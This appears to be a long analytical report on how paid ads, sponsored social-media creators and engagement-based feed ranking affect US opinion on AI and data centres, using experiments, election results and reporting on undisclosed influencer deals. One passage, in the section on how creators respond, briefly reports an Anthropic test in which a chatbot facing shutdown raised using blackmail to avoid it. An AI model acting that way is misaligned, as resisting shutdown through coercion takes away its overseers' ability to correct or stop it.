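Allcott and colleagues put the average price of presidential ads on Meta's platforms at $25.10 per thousand showings. At that price, showing ads to one person ten times costs about 25 cents. If the ads move opinion by 1 percentage point (0.01) and a fifth of this effect remains two months later, each lasting change costs $0.25 ÷ (0.01 × 0.2), or $125. If the ads move opinion by only 0.1 points, each lasting change costs $1,250.

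| Share of the effect that lasts | Cost if the effect is 1 point | Cost if the effect is 0.1 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $25 | $250 |
| 50% | $50 | $500 |
| 20% | $125 | $1,250 |
| 5% | $500 | $5,000 |

The smaller effect is probably more realistic for ads in a feed. If each showing moved opinion by the 0.015 points that Hewitt and colleagues estimated, and the effects simply added up, ten showings would move it by 0.15 points. However, the price could be lower than 25 cents. Judging by its budget and audience size, Acronym paid about $7 per thousand showings, and at that rate every figure in the table would fall by more than two thirds.

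Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that television ads cost $170 per vote. Their own results rule out a cost below about $33 per net vote for Facebook ads, where a switch from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes. They can't rule out that the ads were a good purchase, because at the most optimistic end of their estimates, the ads raised more in donations than they cost.

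A small effect is most valuable when an election is close. If a campaign spends $25,000 to reach all 100,000 voters in a primary and moves 0.1% of them to its side, it gains 100 supporters. That is occasionally enough to decide an election, and the ads cost little compared with the rest of a campaign. It also matters less that the effect fades if the ads run in the last few days before the vote.

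Changing national opinion on AI is much harder. There are about 270 million adults in the United States, so showing ten ads to each would cost about $68 million, somewhat more than Build American AI had in cash when it began its data-centre campaign. If the ads initially shifted opinion by 1 point and a fifth of that effect lasted, the share of Americans who hold the group's view would be 0.2 points higher two months later. If the initial shift were 0.1 points, the share would be 0.02 points higher. The group could show more ads to each person, but the tenth repetition of a message probably persuades fewer people than the first. A candidate can win an election by 0.2 points, but a rise in national support from 50% to 50.2% does not get a bill passed.

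### Why testing favours the richest campaigns

Since nobody can reliably predict which ad will work, a campaign can gain a lot by making several, testing them on random groups and running only the best. The gain depends on how much the ads differ in effectiveness.

In 2020, ads in races for lower offices moved opinion by an average of 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a campaign made five such ads and their effects followed a bell curve, the best would move opinion by about 1.8 points on average. Running that ad instead of one chosen at random would make each dollar of advertising nearly 50% more effective.

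Suppose that making and testing the five ads costs $50,000. A campaign with $10 million has $9.95 million left, which has the same effect as about $14.8 million spent on untested ads. A campaign with $100,000 has $50,000 left, which has the same effect as about $74,000, so it would have done better not to test. The test costs both campaigns the same, but its benefit grows with the amount of advertising they buy afterwards.

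These figures assume that the tests always identify the best ad. But only about 350 people viewed each of those ads, so a weaker ad could easily score highest by chance. In simulations that allowed for such errors, Hewitt and colleagues still found that campaigns should often spend more than 10% of their media budgets on testing. Many campaigns already test their ads. Swayable alone tested ads for Democrats in 20 of the 36 closest House races in 2022, compared with 6 of 30 in 2018.

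Industry-backed groups have had more money than AI safety groups, so they stand to gain more from testing ads. The size of that advantage is uncertain because Hewitt and colleagues excluded ads about issues. Ads varied most in their effects in 2018, when the average effect was also largest. If ads about AI have larger effects than ads about presidential candidates, their effects may also vary more, which would make testing more valuable.

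### Whether election results apply to AI

Most Americans had a firm opinion of Donald Trump by 2020, and their party was a good predictor of it. By contrast, majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, many people take a middle position on its harms and benefits, and very few voters rank it among their main issues.

All of this suggests that ads about AI could persuade more people than presidential ads do. The averages from Swayable's tests fit this, since ads for less prominent offices had larger effects than ads about Trump and Biden. Allcott and colleagues also expect larger effects where voters' views are less settled. However, these comparisons are between elections, and other things also differed, including the "no opinion" answers in 2018.

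Ballot measures are a closer parallel, because voters decide on a policy and usually see no party label beside it. Kalla and Broockman's average of zero applied only to general elections between candidates. They found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where party gives less guidance. In *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, Rogers and Middleton (2015) randomly chose which Oregon precincts would get a group's political mail. The mail shifted votes on the state's ballot initiatives in the direction the group wanted.

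Even so, many people already worry about AI, and Pew's national measure of concern has hardly moved since 2023. An ad that presents AI as an opportunity for workers has to overcome that worry. Advertising might more easily influence opinions on questions viewers have never considered, such as whether federal law should override state AI rules, but the next advertiser may also find it easy to change those opinions back.

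A reasonable guess is that seeing an AI ad once in a survey moves opinion about as much as seeing an ad for a lesser-known candidate, or somewhat more. The effect should still be smaller in real life, since people ignore and forget ads on any subject. Survey experiments with AI messages can test the size of the effect in a survey, but only field experiments can show how much smaller it is in real life.

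### The votes on data centres in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers 41 votes, using results that CNBC gathered. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) covers 47 measures, and the side in favour of restrictions won 46 of them. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio, so they differ only in other states. Both list Harwood, North Dakota, as the only vote that data centres won.

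Few of the votes were close. The side favouring restrictions won a median share of about 77%, and 73% of the roughly 260,000 ballots overall. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of land for data centres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

Towns that hold such votes may be unusually hostile to data centres, because residents often have to organise to get a measure on the ballot, as they did in Wilmington by collecting signatures. But exit polls found similar opposition in a much wider group of voters. Stanciuc reports that 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll would oppose a new data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes big majorities against local construction.

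These results are good evidence of views on data centres but much weaker evidence of views on AI risk. Lundry argues that people were voting on affordability, and that data centres were the part of the problem they could see. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Someone could vote for a ban for those reasons and still use a chatbot every day.

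When the NBC exit poll asked how much AI and data centres had influenced people's choice for Congress, 56% called them a crucial or major factor. That figure is not directly comparable with the 6% who named AI as a top-two issue in The Argument's earlier survey. The exit poll combined AI with data centres and let people call any number of issues major factors, while the earlier survey made respondents choose two.

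The wording on the ballot may have mattered. Lundry found that restrictions won an average of 76% of the vote in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. One of those nine was in Harwood, a town with 430 voters, which rejected a rule requiring reviews of large industrial projects in general by about 75% to 25%. The other eight averaged about 69%, so Harwood accounts for around two fifths of the gap. The measures also differed in what they would do, and their wording was not assigned at random.

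Build American AI had picked Ohio as one of the first states for its data-centre campaign, and data centres lost all 21 local votes there. These defeats don't show that the ads failed, because nobody knows how the same towns would have voted without them, and a statewide campaign may barely have reached those towns. The margins were also so large that data centres would have lost whether the ads worked about as well as ordinary political ads or had no effect at all. At the median, supporters of data centres needed to win over another 27% of voters to reach half. An ad that raised support by 2 points would have left them far short, even if every voter in town had watched it.

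### The races with heavy AI spending

The "back the winners" strategy makes the win rates that super PACs publish a poor measure of persuasion. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, backed the winner in about 92% of its 2026 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Totals for spending on losing campaigns can mislead too. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races called by the morning after the election, and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than four fifths of the losing money was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, so the total shows almost nothing about the AI groups.

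Darline Graham, the AI networks' largest general election bet, lost the South Carolina Senate race to Annie Andrews. Leading the Future's affiliates had spent between $4.1 million and $5.2 million supporting Graham, depending on the count. Voters may have responded to Andrews' attacks on "Data Center Darline". But Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress that day. They also took Republican Senate seats in states where AI groups had spent little, such as Iowa and Kansas. Graham might therefore have lost without any AI money or any argument about data centres.

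Party affiliation also explains the results of several races with smaller spending. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican member of Congress from Colorado, and Evans lost. In Alabama, it had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in a Republican primary, and Marques then lost the general election to a Democrat. Democrats won both seats, although the network could count Colorado as a success and Alabama as a failure. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI spending fight lost.

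The race for governor of Texas is also hard to interpret. Build American AI had praised Greg Abbott's approach to data centres, and he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for a moratorium on building them. However, Stanciuc notes that in September Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. By November both candidates had moved to slow construction, and it was a good year for Hinojosa's party.

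Primaries remove the effect of party, since all the candidates belong to the same one. In the New York primary, Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate, Alex Bores, still lost. Outspending an opponent therefore doesn't guarantee a win. But the result doesn't show whether either group's ads worked, because Bores might have lost by more without Public First's ads, and Micah Lasher might have won without Leading the Future's.

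## Sponsored creators: how the deals work and whether followers change their views

Election campaigns and groups on both sides of the AI debate also pay creators. Followers may listen to a creator they watch every week even if they would scroll past an ad. A five-month experiment suggests that following creators can shift political views a little, but it covered subjects other than AI and can't show the effect of a single sponsored video.

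### From client to viewer

A deal usually starts with a client that wants to spread a message and an agency that knows suitable creators. The agency sends each creator an offer and a brief, which sets out what the video should say and sometimes what it must leave out. The creator films and posts the video, which appears in followers' feeds among unpaid posts.

The money may pass through several more companies before it reaches the creator. Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor of California in 2026, paid the left-wing creator Josh Greene $21,500. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), which first appeared in the New York Times, traces the payment from Steyer's campaign to a firm called Group Project, then to Gutsy Media, then to Greene's agency, UnderCurrent. Reporters could trace it because California makes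 campaigns report payments to subcontractors. Candidates for federal office do not have to report these payments, so the records of a similar deal in a congressional race might show only the first firm.

Creators' fees vary widely. Steyer's campaign paid $400,000 to Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has over 14 million followers on TikTok, and $1,320 to Paige Dunmeyer, who posted dozens of videos for it. Dunmeyer had registered with SideShift, one of several companies that pay little-known creators small sums for large numbers of similar posts, hoping a few will go viral. Dunmeyer lives in Missouri, but weeks later she appeared in another account's videos complaining about the cost of living "here in Michigan".

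### Build American AI's offers

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, hired the agency SM4 to recruit creators. The details come from a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz, whom SM4 had invited to join the campaign. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes the investigation at length. Creators received offers such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to mention China and America and "why beating China is so important".

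The sample text was written in the first person, as a parent who has just learned that "China is trying really hard to beat the US in AI", worries that China could get personal data "from me and my kids", and ends by declaring support for "Team USA". A creator who read it out would be presenting the client's argument as their own discovery.

The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. According to its briefing document, it then sought left-leaning political commentators, business and technology leaders, and men who post about lifestyle. Their followers might well dismiss the same message if it came from an industry group.

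In an Instagram video, Megan Linke, who posts about family and children's sports, explained how AI helps with staying organised and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". In another, Uche Madson told 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would help create jobs. Both creators labelled their videos as ads, but neither named Build American AI, so their followers could not tell that the group behind the message is funded by AI investors and executives.

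An advertiser could buy about 200,000 showings for $5,000 at the average price Allcott and colleagues found for presidential ads on Meta's platforms. A creator's video that costs $5,000 has to reach roughly that many people to match that price. A video with a smaller audience could still be the better purchase, because followers may watch a creator for a full minute but an ad for only a second.

### The campaigns traced to Urban Legend

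The evidence for paid campaigns on X comes mostly from web links. Model Republic found more than 80 influencers who had promoted a series of mostly pro-industry articles over more than a year. It concluded that they were probably working for Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, which declined to comment. Model Republic has ties to The Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies.

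The shortened links usually sent readers through an address called mycreator.studio before they reached the article. That address included codes for the creator and the campaign, so someone could count the clicks each creator produced. Many of the final addresses contained a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Links from an earlier Urban Legend web address, which WIRED identified in 2022, had also passed through mycreator.studio.

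This is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the links, but we can only infer from its usual terms that it paid for any particular post. An archived version of those terms from December 2023 promised creators fees for "conversions", which can include clicks, sign-ups and donations. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also posted a referral link to the firm, inviting followers to become paid influencers.

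The clients are harder to identify. One post was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Part of the evidence for a connection to Innovation Council Action is that some campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, but another client could have paid for those campaigns. Several campaigns helped Nvidia by defending chip sales to China, but this doesn't show that Nvidia paid for them.

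There were at least two dozen campaigns, and their messages varied. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about chips and China. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Some of the articles were probably ads themselves, since the news site Trending Politics had filed four of its five pieces in these campaigns as sponsored. A reader could therefore click on an unlabelled paid post and reach an article that was also paid for.

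### Creators backed by AI safety groups

AI safety groups used to spend most of their money persuading experts and officials. They now also sponsor creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid for an episode of SciShow, a popular YouTube science channel hosted by Hank Green, and for other videos that reached far more people than ControlAI's own channel does.

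Green accepted ControlAI's sponsorship without adopting its view. He said in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions. Such a deal gives the sponsor an audience and some of the channel's credibility, but the presenter may later tell the same audience something different.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funds creators through a "digital media accelerator". It has backed 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A year at that rate would cost $1.2 million, enough for 240 videos at the price SM4 offered.

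The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of their content must be about AI's effects on society. Its dozen or so fellows included former climate activists and a creator who had made videos about romance novels. The 60% rule allows subjects such as workplace automation as well as catastrophe, so funders worried about extinction can end up supporting videos that never mention it. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is about 70% women, mostly covers AI and jobs.

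The table compares the programmes. Dashes mark points that the news coverage leaves open.

| Programme | Pay | Control over content | Disclosure to viewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build American AI, through SM4 | $5,000 offered per TikTok video | Sample lines and a briefing document | Ad label on two Instagram videos, without the sponsor's name |
| Campaigns traced to Urban Legend | Probably a fee per click or other action | An article to link to | None on most posts; one mentioned Build American AI |
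| ControlAI sponsorships | — | — | — |
| Future of Life Institute accelerator | $100,000 a month planned for all projects | — | — |
| Frame Fellowship | — | 60% of content about AI's effects on society | — |

The Frame Fellowship sets only a subject, whereas SM4 offered creators words to say, so fellows have more freedom in each video. But the fellowship may influence them more overall. A creator who took SM4's offer could make one video and return to their usual subject, while the fellowship covers most of what its fellows post for eight weeks. It also brings them to events where people who fear an AI catastrophe explain how to talk about it.

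Disclosure is the hardest thing to compare across the campaigns. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discussed their funding openly with a reporter, whereas the industry-side campaigns became known through a journalist's invitation and traced links. But talking to a reporter doesn't tell a video's viewers who funded it. Ad labels also fit a fellowship poorly, because a creator with eight weeks of support would have to decide whether every video from that period counts as sponsored.

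### What the law and TikTok require

If an AI company pays a creator to recommend its chatbot, the creator has to tell viewers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, requires this for commercial products and services. It doesn't apply the rule to political messages.

The Federal Election Commission says its disclosure rules for traditional political ads do not apply to social media, according to the Miami Herald. CNN (2024) reported that the agency had decided a campaign could pay people to make or promote videos without anyone having to tell viewers about the payment. The money should still appear in the campaign's financial reports, but the entries can be misleading. Chuck Park, a congressional candidate in New York, listed a $300 payment to Josh Greene as "staff salary", although Greene never worked for the campaign.

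Only four states require creators to disclose paid political posts, and their rules cover only state and local races. Enforcement can also be lenient. California's regulator investigated undisclosed posts by creators Steyer had paid, then closed the case without fines (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, 2026).

A video that says America must beat China in AI sells no product and supports no candidate, so neither agency's rules seem to require the creator to name Build American AI. A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in June 2026 would make creators disclose payments from candidates and political committees. Unless it also covers nonprofits that run issue campaigns, it would not apply to this kind of deal.

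TikTok's own written rules are much stricter. They ban all paid political advertising, including payments to creators for political content. But TikTok has trouble enforcing the ban because creators and sponsors agree their deals off the platform. The Mozilla Foundation pointed out this weakness in 2021, when its research found undisclosed payments to TikTok creators across the political spectrum. It is also unclear whether TikTok would count a video about the AI race with China as political.

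The ban can discourage disclosure, because a creator who labels a paid political video gives TikTok a reason to remove it. Sander Jennings, whom Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California paid $22,000, said they had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments for this reason. Reporters found seven posts for Porter whose disclosures were in a section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive. Viewers would have had to click through to find them.

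Some clients forbid disclosure. In June 2026 an agency offered Kendall Boyle, a creator in Michigan, paid work on videos about rising costs. The agency wrote in emails that "the paid partnership label will not be included in any posts" and that the videos would not mention the client, a group with links to a Democratic super PAC. The client said it had followed FEC rules in full, which may well be true.

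### How many creators would hide a payment

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how creators respond to such offers. It invented a consultancy, R&H Strategies, and emailed 60 American political influencers, offering each between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate who matched their politics. It also asked them to "not disclose that the video is paid content".

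Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) reports that 21 creators were interested and raised no objection to the condition, five declined and two asked about it. The other 32 presumably never replied. NewsGuard then held 12 phone interviews with interested creators or their representatives, and nine confirmed that they would hide the payment. Three of the nine were talent managers, one of whom later denied having accepted anything. NewsGuard ended the test before anyone made a video or received money.

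The title of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) overstates the result by saying that 35% of influencers "agree" to such deals. That is the share of the original 60 who expressed interest by email, or 21 people. Only 15% of the 60 confirmed by phone, although that figure might have been higher if NewsGuard had interviewed all 21. At either rate, a client who emailed a few dozen creators could find several willing to take the money without disclosing it.

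Creators with 50,000 to 150,000 followers were the most receptive. Heather Overstreet, a conservative creator from Missouri with 73,200 followers, was one of the two who questioned the offer. She told the callers they were "technically not allowed to do that" and posted a recording of the conversation. The test covered political influencers and election videos, so the share might differ among the parenting and lifestyle creators whom Build American AI approached.

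### An experiment on following creators for five months

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether following creators changes people's views. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From mid-August to late December 2024 they encouraged most of these people to follow five new creators, whom an algorithm chose to suit each person's interests.

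The creators came from three pools of 20. Those in the first were mostly apolitical and posted about topics like food, fashion and humour. They were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, which paid each of them to make about ten fact-checked videos over a year on climate change, democracy, the economy or public health. The second pool contained progressive political commentators, and the third contained creators who almost never discussed politics. One control group received no encouragement to follow anyone. Another received emails and text messages every two weeks that summarised the issues the fellows covered.

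Getting people to watch was difficult, so the researchers randomly varied the incentive. Some participants received only the recommendations, and some also earned $1 for each creator they followed. Others could take nine quizzes about the creators' videos and earn $20 for each quiz they passed. The questions avoided politics so that the quizzes wouldn't teach participants the political content.

The quizzes got people to watch their assigned creators. People who took them reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator over the experiment, and they used social media about 10% more than the control group. Viewing records from people who shared their YouTube histories broadly support these reports. Recommendations without quizzes had only about 30% as much effect on viewing, so the main results concern people with a quiz incentive, about 360 for each type of creator.

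The researchers surveyed everyone shortly before the November election and again in January 2025. The table gives the pre-election results, compared with the control group that received nothing.

| Creators followed | Share of their videos about politics | Correct answers on current politics | Policy views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly apolitical | 20% | 10 points higher | 0.05 SD more liberal |
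| Mostly political | 77% | 19 points higher | 0.02 SD more liberal |
| Non-political | 10% | 5 points higher | 0.10 SD more conservative |

Participants clearly learned something, since the control group answered only 43% of the questions correctly. The evidence that their policy views changed is weaker, because neither progressive group differed from the control group by more than chance could explain. The study's reported effect of about 0.1 SD instead compares the progressive groups with people who followed non-political creators. The gap was 0.15 SD for followers of the mostly apolitical progressive creators and 0.12 SD for followers of the political ones. Much of it arose because the non-political group moved to the right.

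Chmel and colleagues suggest two reasons for that move. The participants were fairly liberal, so spending more time on politically balanced feeds exposed them to more content to the right of their own views. Conservative videos may also have been more persuasive that autumn. The move could be partly due to chance, because the evidence for it weakened once the researchers adjusted for more of the participants' characteristics.

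A sponsor usually wants to know how seeing its message instead of other content affects people who are already scrolling. The non-political group is the better comparison for this, since its members also had five new creators to follow and the same reason to watch them. Compared with that group, the effect is fairly large for political communication. By the rough conversion that Hewitt and colleagues used for vote choice, 0.1 SD is about 5 percentage points, compared with one or two for a typical ad in a survey.

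The estimate is uncertain, though. With the fuller adjustments, the gaps shrink to 0.11 and 0.10 SD, and the 95% margin of error around each just includes zero. The researchers count them as statistically significant because they had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in that direction. By January the gaps in policy views had disappeared.

One effect did last. In the January survey, participants divided $100 among ten nonprofits (four progressive, four conservative and two non-political). Following either type of progressive creator shifted donations towards liberal causes by about 10 percentage points, or 0.15 SD, compared with both the control group and the non-political group. Donations may be a better measure of people's views than answers on a scale. But it's odd that donations still differed when stated views on the same topics no longer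 did, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as proof of lasting persuasion.

Those who followed political creators were also several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Neither progressive group became more likely to register, vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways, and participants did not systematically change which issues they considered most important. These results are discouraging for AI safety groups, which need people who already worry about AI to act on that worry. If the same pattern holds for AI, creators could make followers better informed and slightly more supportive of regulation without making them see AI as a more important issue.

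Some of the researchers manage the Better Internet Initiative, so they had an interest in a positive result. They helped design the study and interpret the findings, but only the academic members of the team could see or analyse the data. The team also published its hypotheses and the plans for its main analyses in advance.

### A shorter study that found no change

In *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026) found no change in political attitudes. In 2023 they randomly assigned political science students at the University of Missouri to watch Democratic-leaning videos, Republican-leaning videos or non-political ones, mostly about animals. The videos had been popular on TikTok in the previous week. The students had to watch a set every day, which also led TikTok to show them more videos of the same kind.

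Accounts of the study's length conflict. Chmel and colleagues say it lasted a month. In Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (2026), Michelangelo Landgrave, one of the study's authors, says it lasted a week, and Campaigns & Elections' *TikTok Isn’t Changing Political Views, a New Study Suggests* gives the same length. Landgrave's account is probably more reliable.

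The two studies may be compatible. A week is a short time to change someone's politics, and politics students may have firmer views than most people their age. The Missouri students watched a selection of popular videos, whereas Chmel's participants got to know five creators. A small study could also easily miss an effect of this size. A simple comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can at least halve that number, but even then few experiments with students would be big enough.

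The Missouri study did find that students who watched political videos from either party for a week felt more sadness, anxiety and anger than those who watched animal videos. Landgrave notes that influencers on both sides relied on negative emotion, because very short videos leave little room for argument. Videos about AI taking jobs or ending humanity could plausibly affect mood in a similar way. If so, someone who sees many of them might report more worry about AI in a poll without having changed their mind about how likely those outcomes are or what the government should do.

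### What a bond with a creator explains

Researchers often attribute creators' influence to the parasocial bond, the one-sided sense of knowing and trusting a media figure. After months of watching a creator talk directly to the camera, answer comments and share details of daily life, followers may treat the creator's opinion much as they would a friend's and check it less carefully than they would a politician's.

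Some of Chmel's results fit this explanation. Participants found the mostly apolitical creators more informative and trustworthy than the other two types. Creators were most persuasive to the participants who felt most connected to them and trusted them most. The apolitical creators were also as persuasive as the political ones while posting far less about politics, so each of their political videos probably had more effect. That would make them the cheaper choice for a sponsor. Build American AI's decision to start with family and lifestyle creators fits this reasoning.

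But the researchers randomly assigned only the creators, so the feeling of connection may be a sign of agreement rather than its cause. Someone who already leans towards a creator's views may both like the creator more and accept the message more readily. The group that got similar information by email and text, without a creator, offers another check. Before the election, its policy views were not clearly different from those of people who followed progressive creators.

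A creator's videos can also persuade people who have no bond with the creator. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included videos by pro-China influencers, some included Chinese state media, and the rest had only non-political videos. The influencers made viewers more favourable to China, while state media made them less so. Most participants could skip videos, and they watched both kinds of pro-China video for about the same time. Four minutes is too short to form much of a bond with a stranger, so the style and content of the videos must account for most of the difference.

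### One sponsored video or months of following

Chmel's experiment is a better model for the Future of Life Institute's funding and the Frame Fellowship than for SM4's offers. In the experiment, the Better Internet Initiative worked with creators for a year, let them choose among its issues and had them make about ten videos each in their own voice. Neither AI programme is a close match, though, because the experiment also paid followers $20 to pass a quiz, which no AI group does.

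Someone who followed five mostly apolitical creators in the experiment watched perhaps 55 to 75 of their videos, of which 11 to 15 were about politics if the selection was typical. A single video for Build American AI would be a small fraction of that. Incerti's experiment shows that a few minutes of exposure can move opinion, but the researchers questioned participants immediately afterwards, when effects are usually strongest. Chmel's participants followed creators for months, and the shift in their policy views had still disappeared by January.

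The participants in Chmel's study were new followers, some of whom watched partly because they were paid. Sponsors, by contrast, pay to reach people who may have chosen to watch a creator for years. Chmel and colleagues therefore think their estimates may be a lower limit on creators' influence. That would be true if a long-standing bond makes a message more persuasive, but long-term followers may already share the creator's opinions, which leaves less room to change them.

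Followers may also resent the message. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York of people who had long commented on Instagram influencers' posts. These loyal followers lost interest when the influencers suddenly became political after war broke out between Israel and Hamas. A parenting creator who abruptly starts talking about the AI race with China runs a similar risk, although a mild line about keeping jobs in America is much less divisive than a war.

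In a direct test, many creators would post a sponsored video to some of their existing followers and an ordinary one to others, and researchers would survey both groups. Chmel and colleagues considered a similar design and explain that it is hard to carry out because creators would have to change the content their income depends on, at a price researchers could afford, and because platforms such as TikTok make it difficult to find out who follows whom.

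### What disclosure might change

Clients who forbid labels presumably believe that a label would weaken the message. They may be right, but none of these three experiments varied whether viewers knew about a payment. Incerti found that influencers' videos persuaded viewers while state media's videos backfired, which suggests that a visible sponsor can make a message less persuasive. However, the videos differed in more than their source, so viewers may simply have found the state broadcasters' videos less appealing.

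Everyone in that experiment also got a general warning beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government, and the influencers still persuaded them. TikTok users are in a similar position if they know that some creators take undisclosed money but can't tell which videos it paid for.

A label on the video itself could work differently, and its wording probably matters. Viewers who see "Ad" learn that the creator had a financial reason to post. "Paid for by Build American AI" would let them look up the group, but most people wouldn't recognize the name and might think it was a patriotic charity. "Paid for by a group that AI investors fund" would be the most informative, but no US rule requires anything like it. Researchers could compare these labels by showing the same video with a different label to each of several random groups of viewers, for about the cost of an ordinary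 survey experiment.

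## How feed ranking selects AI content and affects users' views

A sponsored video about AI reaches few people unless the platform ranks it near the top of their feeds. Platforms rank posts by predicting how each user will react to them, which rewards creators for whatever gets a reaction. One large experiment found that the ranked feed on X (formerly Twitter) changed users' political opinions, but none of the main feed experiments measured opinions on AI.

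### From a new post to the top of a feed

X made much of its ranking process public on 20 January 2026, when it released the code behind its "For You" feed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X explains in its notes to the code that when a user opens the feed, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and uses a search model to find others elsewhere on the platform. Another model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. The system combines those estimates into a score for each post and ranks the posts by score.

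The ranking model uses the user's reactions to make later predictions. If the first people who see a video about AI and job losses tend to share it, the model will predict more sharing among similar users and show the video to more of them. If the first viewers scroll past, the video may hardly spread.

A simple version of the score is:

score = sum of (chance of each reaction × weight of that reaction)

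The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that Twitter's 2023 formula had the same form. The weights set how much each reaction counts. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a platform has to choose between a practical video about using AI to improve a CV and a warning that AI will take most office jobs.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance, practical video | Chance, warning | Points, practical video | Points, warning |
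| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watches to the end | 1 | 40% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Likes | 2 | 8% | 4% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Shares | 10 | 2% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Comments | 10 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Score | | | | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The warning ranks higher, although the user is less likely to finish it or like it. If the platform cut the weight on comments from 10 to 2, the practical video would rank higher, with a score of 0.77 against 0.72. Settings that users can't see therefore partly determine whether a feed favours alarming videos.

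Twitter's ranking weights in 2023 strongly favoured posts that were likely to get replies. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a file that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in the release. Taken at face value, the file made a reply worth 27 retweets or 54 likes, so a 1% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 54% chance of a like. An angry reply presumably counted as much as a grateful one. These figures are a poor guide to how X ranks posts today, because the release left out other important settings and X has since rebuilt its ranking model, and they are even less reliable for TikTok.

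People don't necessarily want to see the posts they react to. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected for them. Platforms still have a commercial reason to rank by engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that long sessions, frequent reactions and return visits give a platform attention to sell to advertisers.

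### How creators respond

Creators can see which of their posts spread, and many adjust the next ones to match. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. At the Frame Fellowship's event in Berkeley, Spartz described a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot that faced shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to avoid it. The video flopped at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

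A more alarming title can get a YouTube video more clicks, which can lead the platform to show it to more people. Spartz's account fits this explanation, but it is one creator's story about a hit, and creators have less reason to talk about title changes that made no difference. To measure the effect of the word "murder", someone would have to show both titles to similar audiences at the same time.

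Spartz has since moved from industry news to stories about how superhuman AI could take over the world, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Ranking can change which videos creators make as well as which ones people see. It could therefore affect even viewers who use a chronological feed, because the creators they follow would already have adapted to ranking.

A catchy title rarely makes up for the lack of an audience. ControlAI has sponsored videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026. An established channel has subscribers, and data on who watched its earlier videos helps the platform predict who else might watch.

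### What popular AI videos are about

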